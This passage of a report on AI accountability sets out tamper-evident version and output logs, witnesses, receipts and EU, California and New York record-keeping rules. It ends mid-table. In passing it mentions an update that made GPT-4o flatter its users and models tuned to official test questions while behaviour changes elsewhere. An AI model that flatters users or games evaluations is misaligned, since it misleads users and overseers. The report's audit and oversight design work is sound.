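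| Readiness for closed models | In commercial use for some services | Prototype, tested on an open model | Possible now if the provider shares its weights or checks itself |
| What stays unproved about the model | That nobody has tampered with the hardware, or loaded extra files after the measurement | That the served software gave the same result as the whole-number version | That answers outside the sample came from the same model |
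| What stays unproved about the service | The effect of any router, filter or prompt outside the TEE | The effect of anything outside the commitment | The effect of anything the auditor didn't rerun |

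## How would a tamper-evident record of versions and outputs work?

A valid attestation or proof identifies a model by its hash, so someone also needs a record of what that hash stood for on the day of the answer. If the provider keeps this record in an ordinary database, it can edit the record after a complaint. A transparency log is a public list that the operator can add to but can't otherwise change without outsiders being able to detect it.

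The simplest tamper-evident list is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If someone changes entry 5, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 6. But whoever controls the storage could change entry 5 and recompute every later hash, as Nakrani (2026) acknowledges in *AuditWeave*, which presents a small library for chaining records of AI-assisted work.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a hash chain on a log of 10,000 simulated actions by an AI agent. The researchers edited or deleted entries at ten positions, and the chain exposed the change at all but the last entry, whose hash wasn't contained in any later entry. They also created forks, in which two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge. The chain never revealed a fork, because each branch was consistent on its own. To detect forks,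 the researchers had to publish hashes of the log on a blockchain, where the operator couldn't change them.

A chain is also slow to check, because linking an old entry to the newest hash means going through every entry in between. Transparency logs use a hash tree (Merkle tree) instead.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair. This gives four values, then two, and finally one, which is the root. If H1–2 is the hash covering entries 1 and 2, somebody who holds entry 3 can check that it is in the log in three steps:

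| Step | The checker has | The log supplies | Hashing the two together gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H3, computed from the entry | H4 | H3–4 |
| 2 | H3–4 | H1–2 | H1–4 |
| 3 | H1–4 | H5–8 | The root |

If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log. To fake this, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible for SHA-256 as far as anyone knows.

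Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a billion entries needs 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than a kilobyte. *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's specification for logs of website certificates, also requires the log to put one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each joined pair of hashes before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

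### Proving that the log only grew

The operator periodically publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the number of entries and the root. Suppose an auditor saved a checkpoint in March, when the log had four entries, and gets another in April, when it has eight. The March root is H1–4. The auditor gets H5–8 from the log, hashes the two together, and compares the result with the April root. If the operator had altered entry 2 in between, they would not match.

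Some sizes take a few more hashes. If the log grew from six entries to eight, the proof would contain H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. The first two reproduce the old root, and all three together reproduce the new one. Under Laurie and colleagues' rules, a proof for a log of a billion entries never needs more than 31 hashes.

### Why independent witnesses have to compare logs

A provider could still keep two logs, each of which only grows. Suppose it loosens a medical filter on 3 March. It could show its users' software a log that contains the change and show the regulator one that doesn't. Both logs would pass every test described so far. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem outside their specification and say people therefore have to trust each log's operator.

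If the provider showed the regulator and the users different logs, they could detect it by comparing checkpoints, since two logs with the same number of entries should have the same root. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft standard for logs of encryption keys, notes that such a fork is permanent. Once two logs differ, their roots never match again, so the provider would have to keep the regulator and the users from ever comparing checkpoints.

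Independent servers called witnesses make this comparison routinely. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log produces a new checkpoint, the witness requires proof that entries have only been added, then signs it. The users' software rejects any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda builds a working log of encryption keys that requires signatures from two of three witnesses. This requirement adds less than a second to each new checkpoint.

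If a log has ten witnesses but needs only three signatures, a dishonest operator could show one version of the log to witnesses 1 to 3 and another to witnesses 4 to 6. Valsorda proposes that anyone monitoring the log receive signatures from at least eight of the ten witnesses, because any group of eight must include at least one member of any group of three.

Requiring signatures from two of three witnesses is safe only if the witness shared by any two pairs is honest. In Valsorda's demonstration, Geomys runs both the log and one of the three witnesses. If that witness signed two conflicting versions of the log, the other two could each honestly sign a different one, and both versions would have enough signatures. An AI provider should therefore not run any of the witnesses in such a small group.

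Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 dedicated devices held by trusted custodians, but one organisation, TrustFabric, is responsible for them all. Witnesses also don't check whether the entries are true, so the entries can consist entirely of hashes. IETF's *CLL* (2026), an early draft, describes logs of this kind, which witnesses can check without seeing the operator's secrets.

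### What existing logs have caught

Websites use certificates to prove their identity to browsers. Many companies, called certificate authorities, can issue them, and a careless or compromised authority can issue a site's certificate to an impostor. In 2011, attackers used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of false certificates. That attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have signed a receipt for it, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

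A 2025 case shows the system's strengths and weaknesses. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the authority Fina had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that helps devices find websites. Fina said they were for internal testing. On 3 September, an outsider reported the certificates publicly in *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), while three were still valid. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

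The first of these certificates dated from February 2024, more than 18 months before anyone raised the alarm. Cloudflare runs a service that warns customers about suspicious certificates, but it didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also mishandled two private reports. Software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 usually doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left them out. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". A log of AI versions would have the same two weaknesses unless users' software rejected unlogged systems and somebody regularly read the entries.

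Sigstore does a similar job for software. Developers sign their releases, and a public log called Rekor records each signature. If a thief uses a developer's account to publish a malicious release, the developer can get an alert about the new entry. According to Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), most of the benefit is lost if nobody monitors the log. The article explains how monitoring would expose such a theft but gives no example of this happening, so the evidence for Certificate Transparency is stronger.

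Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* reports that NVIDIA's catalogue adopted Sigstore signatures for models in July 2025. Someone who downloads a signed model can check the file, but users of a hosted model can't, so they need another way to link the answers they receive to the log.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute provides such a link because the public list its servers must match is a transparency log. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish every production version of the server software and record it in the log. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the arrangement to servers in Google's cloud.

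However, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that the software lacks reproducible builds, which would let outsiders compile the source code and get exactly the same file. Outsiders can confirm that a server runs the file in the log, but without reproducible builds they have a harder time working out what that file does.

### What a version record would contain

An AI provider could describe each served configuration in ten fields:

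| Field | What the provider enters | What it helps others check |
|---|---|---|
| Name and number | The public model name, a serial number and the hash of the previous record | Whether a record is missing |
| Weights | Hashes of the exact files in use, including any small sets of extra weights | Whether the provider retrained or compressed the model |
| System prompt | A commitment to the standing text, with blanks for details such as the date | Whether the instructions changed |
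| Filters | Hashes of the classifiers and commitments to their thresholds | Why refusals became more common |
| Routing rules | A commitment to the rules and a list of the models a request may reach | Whether another model could have answered |
| Software, tools and settings | Hashes of the serving software, a list of tools and the default sampling settings | Whether a fault began with a software update |
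| Scope | The products, regions and share of users affected | Who received a gradual rollout |
| Effective time | The exact start and, in a later entry, the end | Which record applied to an answer |
| Evaluation | The hash of the safety report and the number of the record it tested | Whether the tested system is the one in use |
| Signature | The provider's digital signature | Who made the statement |

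Ten fields is realistic. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, reports from industrial experience that eight to twelve fields are often enough for records in medicine and drug development.

The secret fields need commitments because outsiders could guess the value behind a plain hash. A filter threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has only 101 possible values, and anyone could hash them all in an instant.

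The evaluation field would let outsiders link a provider's answers to a safety test, which Abraham and Bucknall found was impossible at all nine providers they scored. Suppose a report gives test results for the system described in record 41, and the service now uses record 44. A reader who compares the two records might find that only the filter changed, and conclude that the refusal tests need repeating but the tests of the model's knowledge probably don't.

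The record could also include how the model was trained. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a training platform that itself hashes and signs the data, settings and finished model, so nobody has to rely on the developer's description. It is a proof of concept for fairly simple models and doesn't cover what happens after training.

A version log would have helped people investigating the Claude faults of August 2025. It would have had new entries on 25 August for the misconfigured servers, on 26 August for the removal of the workaround and on 29 August for the routing change. No entry would have been marked as a mistake, but users who complained on 29 August would have had three dated changes to investigate. Instead, they had to wait until September for an explanation.

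A provider could also point users to an old record. As Valsorda notes, a proof that an entry is in the log doesn't show that it is the latest one. But a log of version records would be small enough for anyone to download in full and check for a later entry. If a provider had 20 models and changed each 1,000 times a year, the log would grow by only 20,000 entries. Readers would also have to check the time on the witnesses' signatures, since the provider could show them an out-of-date copy of the log.

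### What an output record would contain

An output record links one answer to one version record. If someone asks at 14:05 on 3 March whether two medicines are safe to take together, the provider would record:

- a serial number and the time
- a salted hash of everything the model read, including earlier messages and attached files
- a salted hash of the answer
- the hash of the version record in force
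- the random seed, if auditors are to rerun the request
- the provider's signature

A salt is a random number like the one in a commitment. Without one, someone who suspected a colleague of asking about a certain medicine could hash a list of likely questions and look for a match. The request and the answer need separate salts, so that a user can reveal one without making the other easier to guess.

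Because every hash has the same length, the record also doesn't reveal how long the conversation was. Kao warns that in ordinary logs, an unusually large entry might show that a patient had uploaded a scan.

A large service could collect each minute's records in a tree and enter only the tree's root in the public log, since it would be impractical for witnesses to check every answer separately. If the service gave a million answers a minute, 20 hashes would link one answer to its minute's root, and another 20 would link that root to a log covering a whole year. The proof would be about 1.3 kilobytes.

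### Receipts that users keep

The provider could send a signed receipt with each answer. It would contain the output record, the salts and a deadline for adding the record to the log. The user's app would store the receipt and, after the deadline, ask for proof that the record was in the log. If the provider couldn't supply that proof, the receipt would be evidence that the provider had broken its promise. Certificate logs already issue signed timestamps that work this way.

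In a dispute over the medicines, the user would show the court the answer, the salt and the receipt. The court would hash the answer with the salt and compare the result with the signed value. If the user had changed "not safe" to "safe", the hashes wouldn't match. If the hashes matched, the provider couldn't plausibly deny having sent the answer. A user might still leave out the next message, in which the model corrected itself, so the provider would need a way to produce the rest of the conversation.

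The timing of the receipt also matters, because if the software replies before saving the record, a crash in between loses the record. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built signed receipts for decisions about whether a policy allows an AI request. These receipts record whether the software waited until the record was in permanent storage before replying.

Waiting for each record to reach permanent storage slows the system down. On one Apple computer, the median time to create a signed record rose from 0.14 milliseconds without waiting to 16 milliseconds with it, and the rate fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 240. The delay hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. The lower rate matters more, because it allows only about 21 million answers a day. A large provider would need many such systems, or would have to save several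 records at once.

### Notarised web transcripts

Users can also get evidence without the provider's help, but a screenshot is easy to fake. A recording of the encrypted data is also easy to fake, because the browser and the website share the secret keys that protect their connection, and a user could use them to forge a message from the website.

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves this by adding a third party, the notary. The user's computer and the notary each hold part of the browser's key, and they run the browser's side of the connection together. The user can't forge the website's replies without the notary's help, and the notary can't read them. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the conversation. The user can later reveal some parts and black out others, such as a name or password.

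The result is good evidence that a particular website sent those words. It doesn't show which model produced them, though it preserves any model name the website displayed. A user and a notary working together could forge a transcript, so a court would want a notary with no interest in the case.

Selective disclosure can also mislead. An instruction the user gave the chatbot in an earlier session might explain a strange answer but would not appear in the transcript. The user also has to start the process before the conversation, so it suits researchers and auditors better than someone who discovers only afterwards that an answer was harmful.

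### What do these records cost?

Several small systems from 2026 offer cost estimates, including Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, which packages whole sessions by AI agents as signed evidence.

| System | What it recorded | Median or average time | Other measurements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Steps in AI-assisted work | 0.022 milliseconds per event | 1.2 seconds to verify 100,000 events | Open-source library |
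| Kao | Artificial events | 0.028 milliseconds per event | About 35,000 events a second on one processor core | Prototype |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Mostly simulated agent actions | 0.048 milliseconds per event | 512 bytes per event; $2.30 to publish hashes for 100,000 | Prototype |
| Beshane | Policy decisions | 0.14 milliseconds, or 16 if it waits for permanent storage | 97 milliseconds to seal a batch of 100,000 | Research prototype |
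| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Agent sessions | Not comparable | At most 61.6 requests a second; the slowest 1% took about 27 seconds or more | Experimental |

Hashing and signing take little time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their system adds 0.048 milliseconds per event, but that includes the 0.020 milliseconds their ordinary log already took, so the increase is about 0.027 milliseconds. At 512 bytes per record, a million records would take up about half a gigabyte, a tiny fraction of the space FlashProve's proofs would need.

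The cost of publishing depends on the number of batches, not the number of answers. The $2.30 covers 1,000 batches of 100 events and assumes low fees on a cheap blockchain network. The same job would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A provider that published one root a minute on the cheaper network would pay about $3.30 a day. With a witnessed log, it might pay nothing, since Valsorda describes public witnesses that organisations run for free.

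None of these systems handled the traffic of a large chatbot. NovaFabric was limited by how its software queued work, so fast hashing doesn't guarantee a fast service, though better engineering might remove that limit. Beshane also admits that an earlier paper on the same project reported speeds that its released software did not reproduce.

### What if the provider leaves something out?

A log contains only what the provider enters. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that their recorder can't detect an action that bypasses it. In tests, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to a model or tool, but captured only about 65% of the overall evidence the test scenarios called for, because it didn't yet record some kinds of event.

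Receipts make omissions much harder to hide. If the user's software rejects answers without receipts, as browsers reject unlogged certificates, the provider can't simply skip a record. If the provider issues a receipt but never logs the record, the software will detect the omission after the logging deadline. Two users can also compare the serial numbers on their receipts to find out if the provider used the same number twice.

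An auditor could test the system from ordinary accounts and keep the receipts. If the provider failed to log 1% of its answers at random, an auditor who checked 300 receipts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record. This wouldn't catch a provider that left out only the answers given to a few chosen people, unless those people checked their own receipts.

If a provider changed its system prompt without logging a new version, its receipts would still point to the old version record, and each one would be a signed false statement.

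### What if the record is false?

A log preserves false statements as well as true ones. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that someone with the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check of the record will reveal that it is false. To check whether a record is true, an auditor would need access to the weights, attestation, or a proof of the computation.

Even so, a false statement in a log is more useful to investigators than a missing or editable one. xAI's public copy of Grok's prompts lacked the line that the company blamed for the antisemitic replies of July 2025, but xAI had made no signed promise that the copy was complete. With a version log, xAI would have had a signed record of the prompt in force on 8 July, which investigators could have compared with the company's explanation.

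The log would also let readers verify the original wording of documents that companies revise. When Anthropic rewrote its description of Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards, readers had to rely on other people's copies of the first version. If Anthropic had logged the hash of the original system card, anyone could have confirmed that those copies were genuine.

### Privacy and the right to deletion

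Append-only logs conflict with privacy law. In the European Union, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, with some exceptions, but deleting an entry would break the log. The provider can avoid this conflict by putting only hashes in the log and storing the conversations and salts in a separate database, from which it can delete them.

Once the provider has deleted the text and the salt, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the remaining hash. A user who kept the answer and receipt could still prove what the chatbot had said. Keeping the text out of the log also stops people from using a chatbot to place illegal material in a public list that nobody can edit. Valsorda's log stores hashes of users' encryption keys for the same reason.

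Encryption makes deletion easier, since the provider can destroy a key instead of finding every copy of a conversation. But in the system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, the software calculates each event's key from a key shared by the whole batch, so an operator who deletes one event's key can calculate it again. Deleting the shared key would make every other event in the batch unreadable, unless the operator had first protected those events with new keys. A provider that expects individual deletion requests should therefore give every conversation its own random key.

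Whether destroying keys satisfies European law may depend on the country and on what other information remains, so Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does. A record with an account number and an exact time could identify someone even if its hashes revealed nothing. The public log should therefore contain no account details, and publishing only one root per minute would also hide when each person used the service.

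Different parts of the record can have different retention periods. The provider could keep version records indefinitely, because they contain no conversations, and keep output hashes for several years. It could delete the text of conversations after perhaps 90 days unless the user or a court asked it to keep one. Valsorda points out that losing the original data looks the same as refusing to hand it over. A published schedule would help a court tell these apart, since it would expect a conversation to be missing after 100 days but not after five.

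The stored text is the main danger, because a provider that fails or is sold may pass its users' conversations to a company they never chose. The risk is greatest with companion chatbots, since people confide in them. If the provider kept only salted hashes and left the text and salts with its users, a buyer would receive nothing readable.

But the same conversations may be the most important evidence after a death. Families have sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over the deaths of minors who used them. If the text existed only on a child's phone, a family that couldn't open the phone might be unable to recover it. A short retention period would therefore need an exception for deaths and serious injuries, and families would need a quick way to ask the provider to preserve the text.

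## What do current laws require providers to record and disclose?

The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require some of the information that a tamper-evident log of versions and outputs would contain, but none of them requires such a log. The EU's rules are the most detailed, but the strictest of them cover only certain uses of AI and don't apply until December 2027.

### Logs of high-risk systems

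The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies most of its record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for listed sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. A general chatbot that answers a question about two medicines is normally in neither group, so the logging rules would not have covered most of the incidents described earlier.

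These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, had reached the draft voting stage in 2025. Following the finished standard will give providers a legal presumption of compliance only if the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard and lists it in its Official Journal.

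*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

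Even that list leaves out the model version. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody can trace a substantial modification without recording versions. But a provider might then log "version 3.2" rather than a hash of the weights, and the regulator would have little basis in the article to object.

*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Each has to keep only the logs it controls. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. Data protection law can also change the period.

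If someone is harmed in March but doesn't suspect the software until November, both sets of logs could be gone by then. A hospital that uses a hosted system may never have had its own copy of the logs. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that relying on the supplier's logs is risky because a system often outlasts the contract for it.

Providers must keep technical documentation for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. It must describe the version, its relation to earlier versions and relevant changes over the system's lifetime. Four years after an answer, an authority could therefore still learn which versions had existed, but might no longer be able to learn which one gave that answer.

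National authorities can demand the documentation and logs if they give reasons. Providers must also show that a system complies if asked in this way, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through these authorities. The AI Act gives people affected by a system no general right to see the logs, though data protection law may entitle them to a copy of their own personal data.

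Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't mention hash chains, signatures or copies held by outsiders. A provider could comply by using an ordinary database that its own staff can edit, although giving false information to an authority can lead to a fine.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, argues that logging inputs, outputs and versions would still not be enough, because many failures arise from how people delegate work to a system and supervise it. For instance, a log might show that a doctor accepted a rating, but not whether anyone had made clear that the doctor was supposed to check it.

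### When an update makes a system new

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment for any "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

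A hiring tool that begins deciding whom to dismiss has clearly changed its purpose. A retrained version that ranks applicants slightly differently is harder to classify. The provider is the first to classify an update, and for every listed purpose except biometrics it also carries out the assessment itself. If the provider decides an update is minor, no outsider has to review that decision before the update goes live.

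The 2026 amendments make this decision more important. A system on the market before the new rules apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and replaces the model inside it a year later has a reason to call the replacement insignificant, or not to mention it. A regulator would want the tool's version history to check, but the Act's logging and documentation duties don't apply to the tool until a significant change occurs.

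Customers can also take on a provider's duties, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original company must then supply documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing on the information it will provide. The buyer could use that contract to require notice of every model update, which matters if its software calls the model by an alias rather than a fixed version.

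Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Under the amendments, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary template for these plans, replacing the binding template originally planned. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. A provider could include regular drift tests in its plan, but the template may not specify how sensitive those tests should be.

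### Approving changes in advance

The AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar idea further for medical devices with predetermined change control plans.

A manufacturer submits such a plan with its application to sell a device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance describes three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application.

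Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from more hospitals if the new version finds at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version found 93%, the company could not release it under the plan. Teaching the software to detect a different disease would also fall outside the plan and probably require a new application.

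This approach lets a company update a product quickly while the regulator controls the limits. It works best when the product has one purpose and a measurable standard of success. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and an update that makes it better at programming may make its medical advice worse. Its provider could still agree with the regulator on limits for particular risks, such as the share of dangerous requests the chatbot answers. The FDA's plans apply only to medical devices, so they would not cover an ordinary chatbot merely because people ask it about medicines.

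### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 of the *EU AI Act* requires providers to keep technical documentation up to date and supply it on request to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, or to national authorities. This duty has applied to providers placing new models on the market since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, evaluating models and imposing fines.

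Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must also test those models, reduce risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review. *Article 55* requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. This information may help a regulator, but outside researchers will usually not see it.

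The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail. It is voluntary, but providers of systemic-risk models who don't follow it must show another adequate way to comply. Under its transparency chapter, a company keeps earlier versions of its documentation for ten years after the model's release. The documentation form also has a field for available evidence that the model is authentic. The suggested evidence is a hash for a model that people download, but only the endpoint's web address for a hosted one, which identifies where requests go but not which weights process them.

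The Code's safety chapter requires a model report, in which the company explains to the AI Office why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. New tools or more computation per answer can do so, even if the weights stay the same. If the cause is a deliberate change by the company, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing that change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

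These rules therefore cover more than the weights. But they concern systemic risk, so a prompt edit that made a chatbot slightly worse at advising on medicines would probably not require a new report. The company is also the first to decide what "materially" means.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most modifications to another company's general-purpose model don't make the modifying company the provider of a new model. The accompanying guidelines suggest an indicative threshold, under which a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and ignores many changes to the surrounding system. Editing a system prompt, for example, uses no training computation and so falls below the threshold.

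The 2026 amendments also give the AI Office powers over most products whose provider built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. The office can order a company to give access to its system and to keep any data needed to check compliance. If the company refuses to supply information, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office generally has five years to act against an infringement, but the minimum period for keeping a high-risk system's logs is six months, and a retention order cannot recover records that have already been deleted.

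### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

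SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model meets that description. Critics can then compare the company's rule with what it does, but a company that sets a high threshold can follow its own rule and publish very little. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from their reports, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

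As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's SB 53. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, whereas SB 53 generally allows 15 days. Faster reports would help investigators preserve evidence, but most silent updates never cause an incident serious enough to report.

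| Record | Who is responsible | Minimum period | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system (EU) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Six months | Authorities, on request |
| Technical documentation of a high-risk system, including its monitoring plan (EU) | Provider | Ten years | Authorities, on request |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model (EU) | Provider | Ten years under the Code | Authorities, on request; companies that build on the model get a part |
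| Model report on systemic risks (EU) | Providers that follow the Code's safety chapter | Ten years | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Transparency report (California) | Developer of a frontier model | Five years for the full text of a redacted report | Everyone, except for redacted parts |

None of these records has to be tamper-evident. California's report is the only one that the public can count on seeing.

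### Which changes are big enough to report?

Companies change their models too often for a full safety assessment each time. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI website about research by the non-profit Future Society, analyses 143 updates that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI announced between October 2023 and January 2025. It finds that 61.1% of them could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety and security.

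The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the article counts new features and wider distribution, as well as greater capability, as possible sources of risk. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of updates out of 143, so the researchers may have calculated them from a smaller set. They worked from changelogs, so they could not count unannounced updates.

The article recommends full risk assessments for updates that add capabilities or features or bring a model to new platforms, and simpler assessments or none for minor improvements. If 61.1% of the updates needed a full assessment, each company would have had to complete about one a month, which is feasible for a large developer. But the scheme would have required a full assessment when Google launched its Gemini app on iPhones, and might have exempted the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because OpenAI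 expected that update to have only a subtle effect. The category is chosen before release, so it depends on the provider's prediction of what the update will do.

Abraham and Bucknall propose measuring the effects as well. They would replace the vague wording in current rules with three triggers, each leading to a different duty:

- **Capability:** the provider must repeat its full evaluation if a model's benchmark scores or refusals change by more than a set amount, or if it gains a dangerous ability it didn't have before.
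- **Drift:** the provider must update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold.
- **Component:** the provider must log and disclose any change to parts such as the system prompt, filters, search system, tools or router within a fixed time, whatever the effect.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of answers. The component trigger would have required a dated entry for this change, even though Anthropic's early tests had found no harm. The drift trigger would probably have applied too, since shorter answers are easy to measure. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, so the capability trigger would have applied at a 2% threshold but not at 5%.

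The return of old instructions to Grok in July 2025 is a harder case because, according to xAI, an update to other code brought them back. A rule that covered only edits to the official prompt file might not have produced a log entry. To catch such a change, the provider would need to hash the standing instructions that actually reach the model and compare that hash with the last one it logged. Logging each new hash would add almost no overhead.

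The other two triggers are more expensive to apply because a provider has to test each change to find out whether it crosses a threshold. A model that changes 1,000 times a year would need nearly three rounds of tests a day. The provider could test each day's changes together and deploy an urgent safety fix before testing it. Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to object to the expense, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They note that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules on reporting changes, but they don't claim that AI carries identical risks.

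Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and chance affects whether a model crosses it. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests and the threshold is a change of five percentage points. If its answers vary independently, two tests of 200 requests each would differ by at least that much about one time in ten, even if nothing had changed. With 2,000 requests per test, this would almost never happen. A rule therefore has to specify the test size as well as the threshold.

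A provider could also make five small updates that each lower the refusal rate by two points. If it compared each version only with the one before, no update would cross the threshold, even though the rate would fall by ten points in total. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would prevent this.

Companies may also tune their models to the official test questions while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but accept that neither would remove the problem. The component trigger is less vulnerable because a provider can't avoid it by getting better scores. But it would miss retraining, since their list covers the parts around the model and not its weights. Adding new weights to the list would fix this with little extra work.

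Outsiders would also need permission to run their own tests, which some providers' terms restrict. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. The commercial condition could exclude paid auditors and businesses checking a model they buy, though both have good reasons to test it. The notice should come after the test, because a provider that heard about it beforehand could watch for the tester's requests.

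## What could a regulator, court or auditor verify with such records?

Version and output records matter most when a company and someone harmed by its model disagree about what happened. An invented case helps show how much each kind of record could settle.

### One harmful answer, nine questions

At 14:05 on 3 March, a woman asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. It tells her they are. She takes both and spends the next week in hospital with internal bleeding. In November her lawyer asks the chatbot the same question and gets a clear warning. The provider has changed both the weights and the system prompt since March. It replies that its model warns people about this combination.

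Suppose the following happened, though nobody outside the company knows it yet. Outside evaluators tested the configuration described in version record 41. On 1 March the provider loosened its medical filter for 5% of users, including the woman, and wrote record 42 to describe the change. It reversed the change on 20 March.

A lawyer might have four levels of evidence, each of which includes the ones before it. The first is the company's own logs, which its staff can edit. The second adds signed receipts, which users keep and which tie an answer to a time and a version record. The third adds a public log of version records and hashes of output records, and independent witnesses check this log. At the fourth level, the hardware also signs a statement of what it loaded.

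| Question | Company logs alone | Plus signed receipts | Plus a witnessed public log | Plus attested serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this system produce this answer? | The company's word | The provider sent the answer | The provider sent the answer | The attested system produced it |
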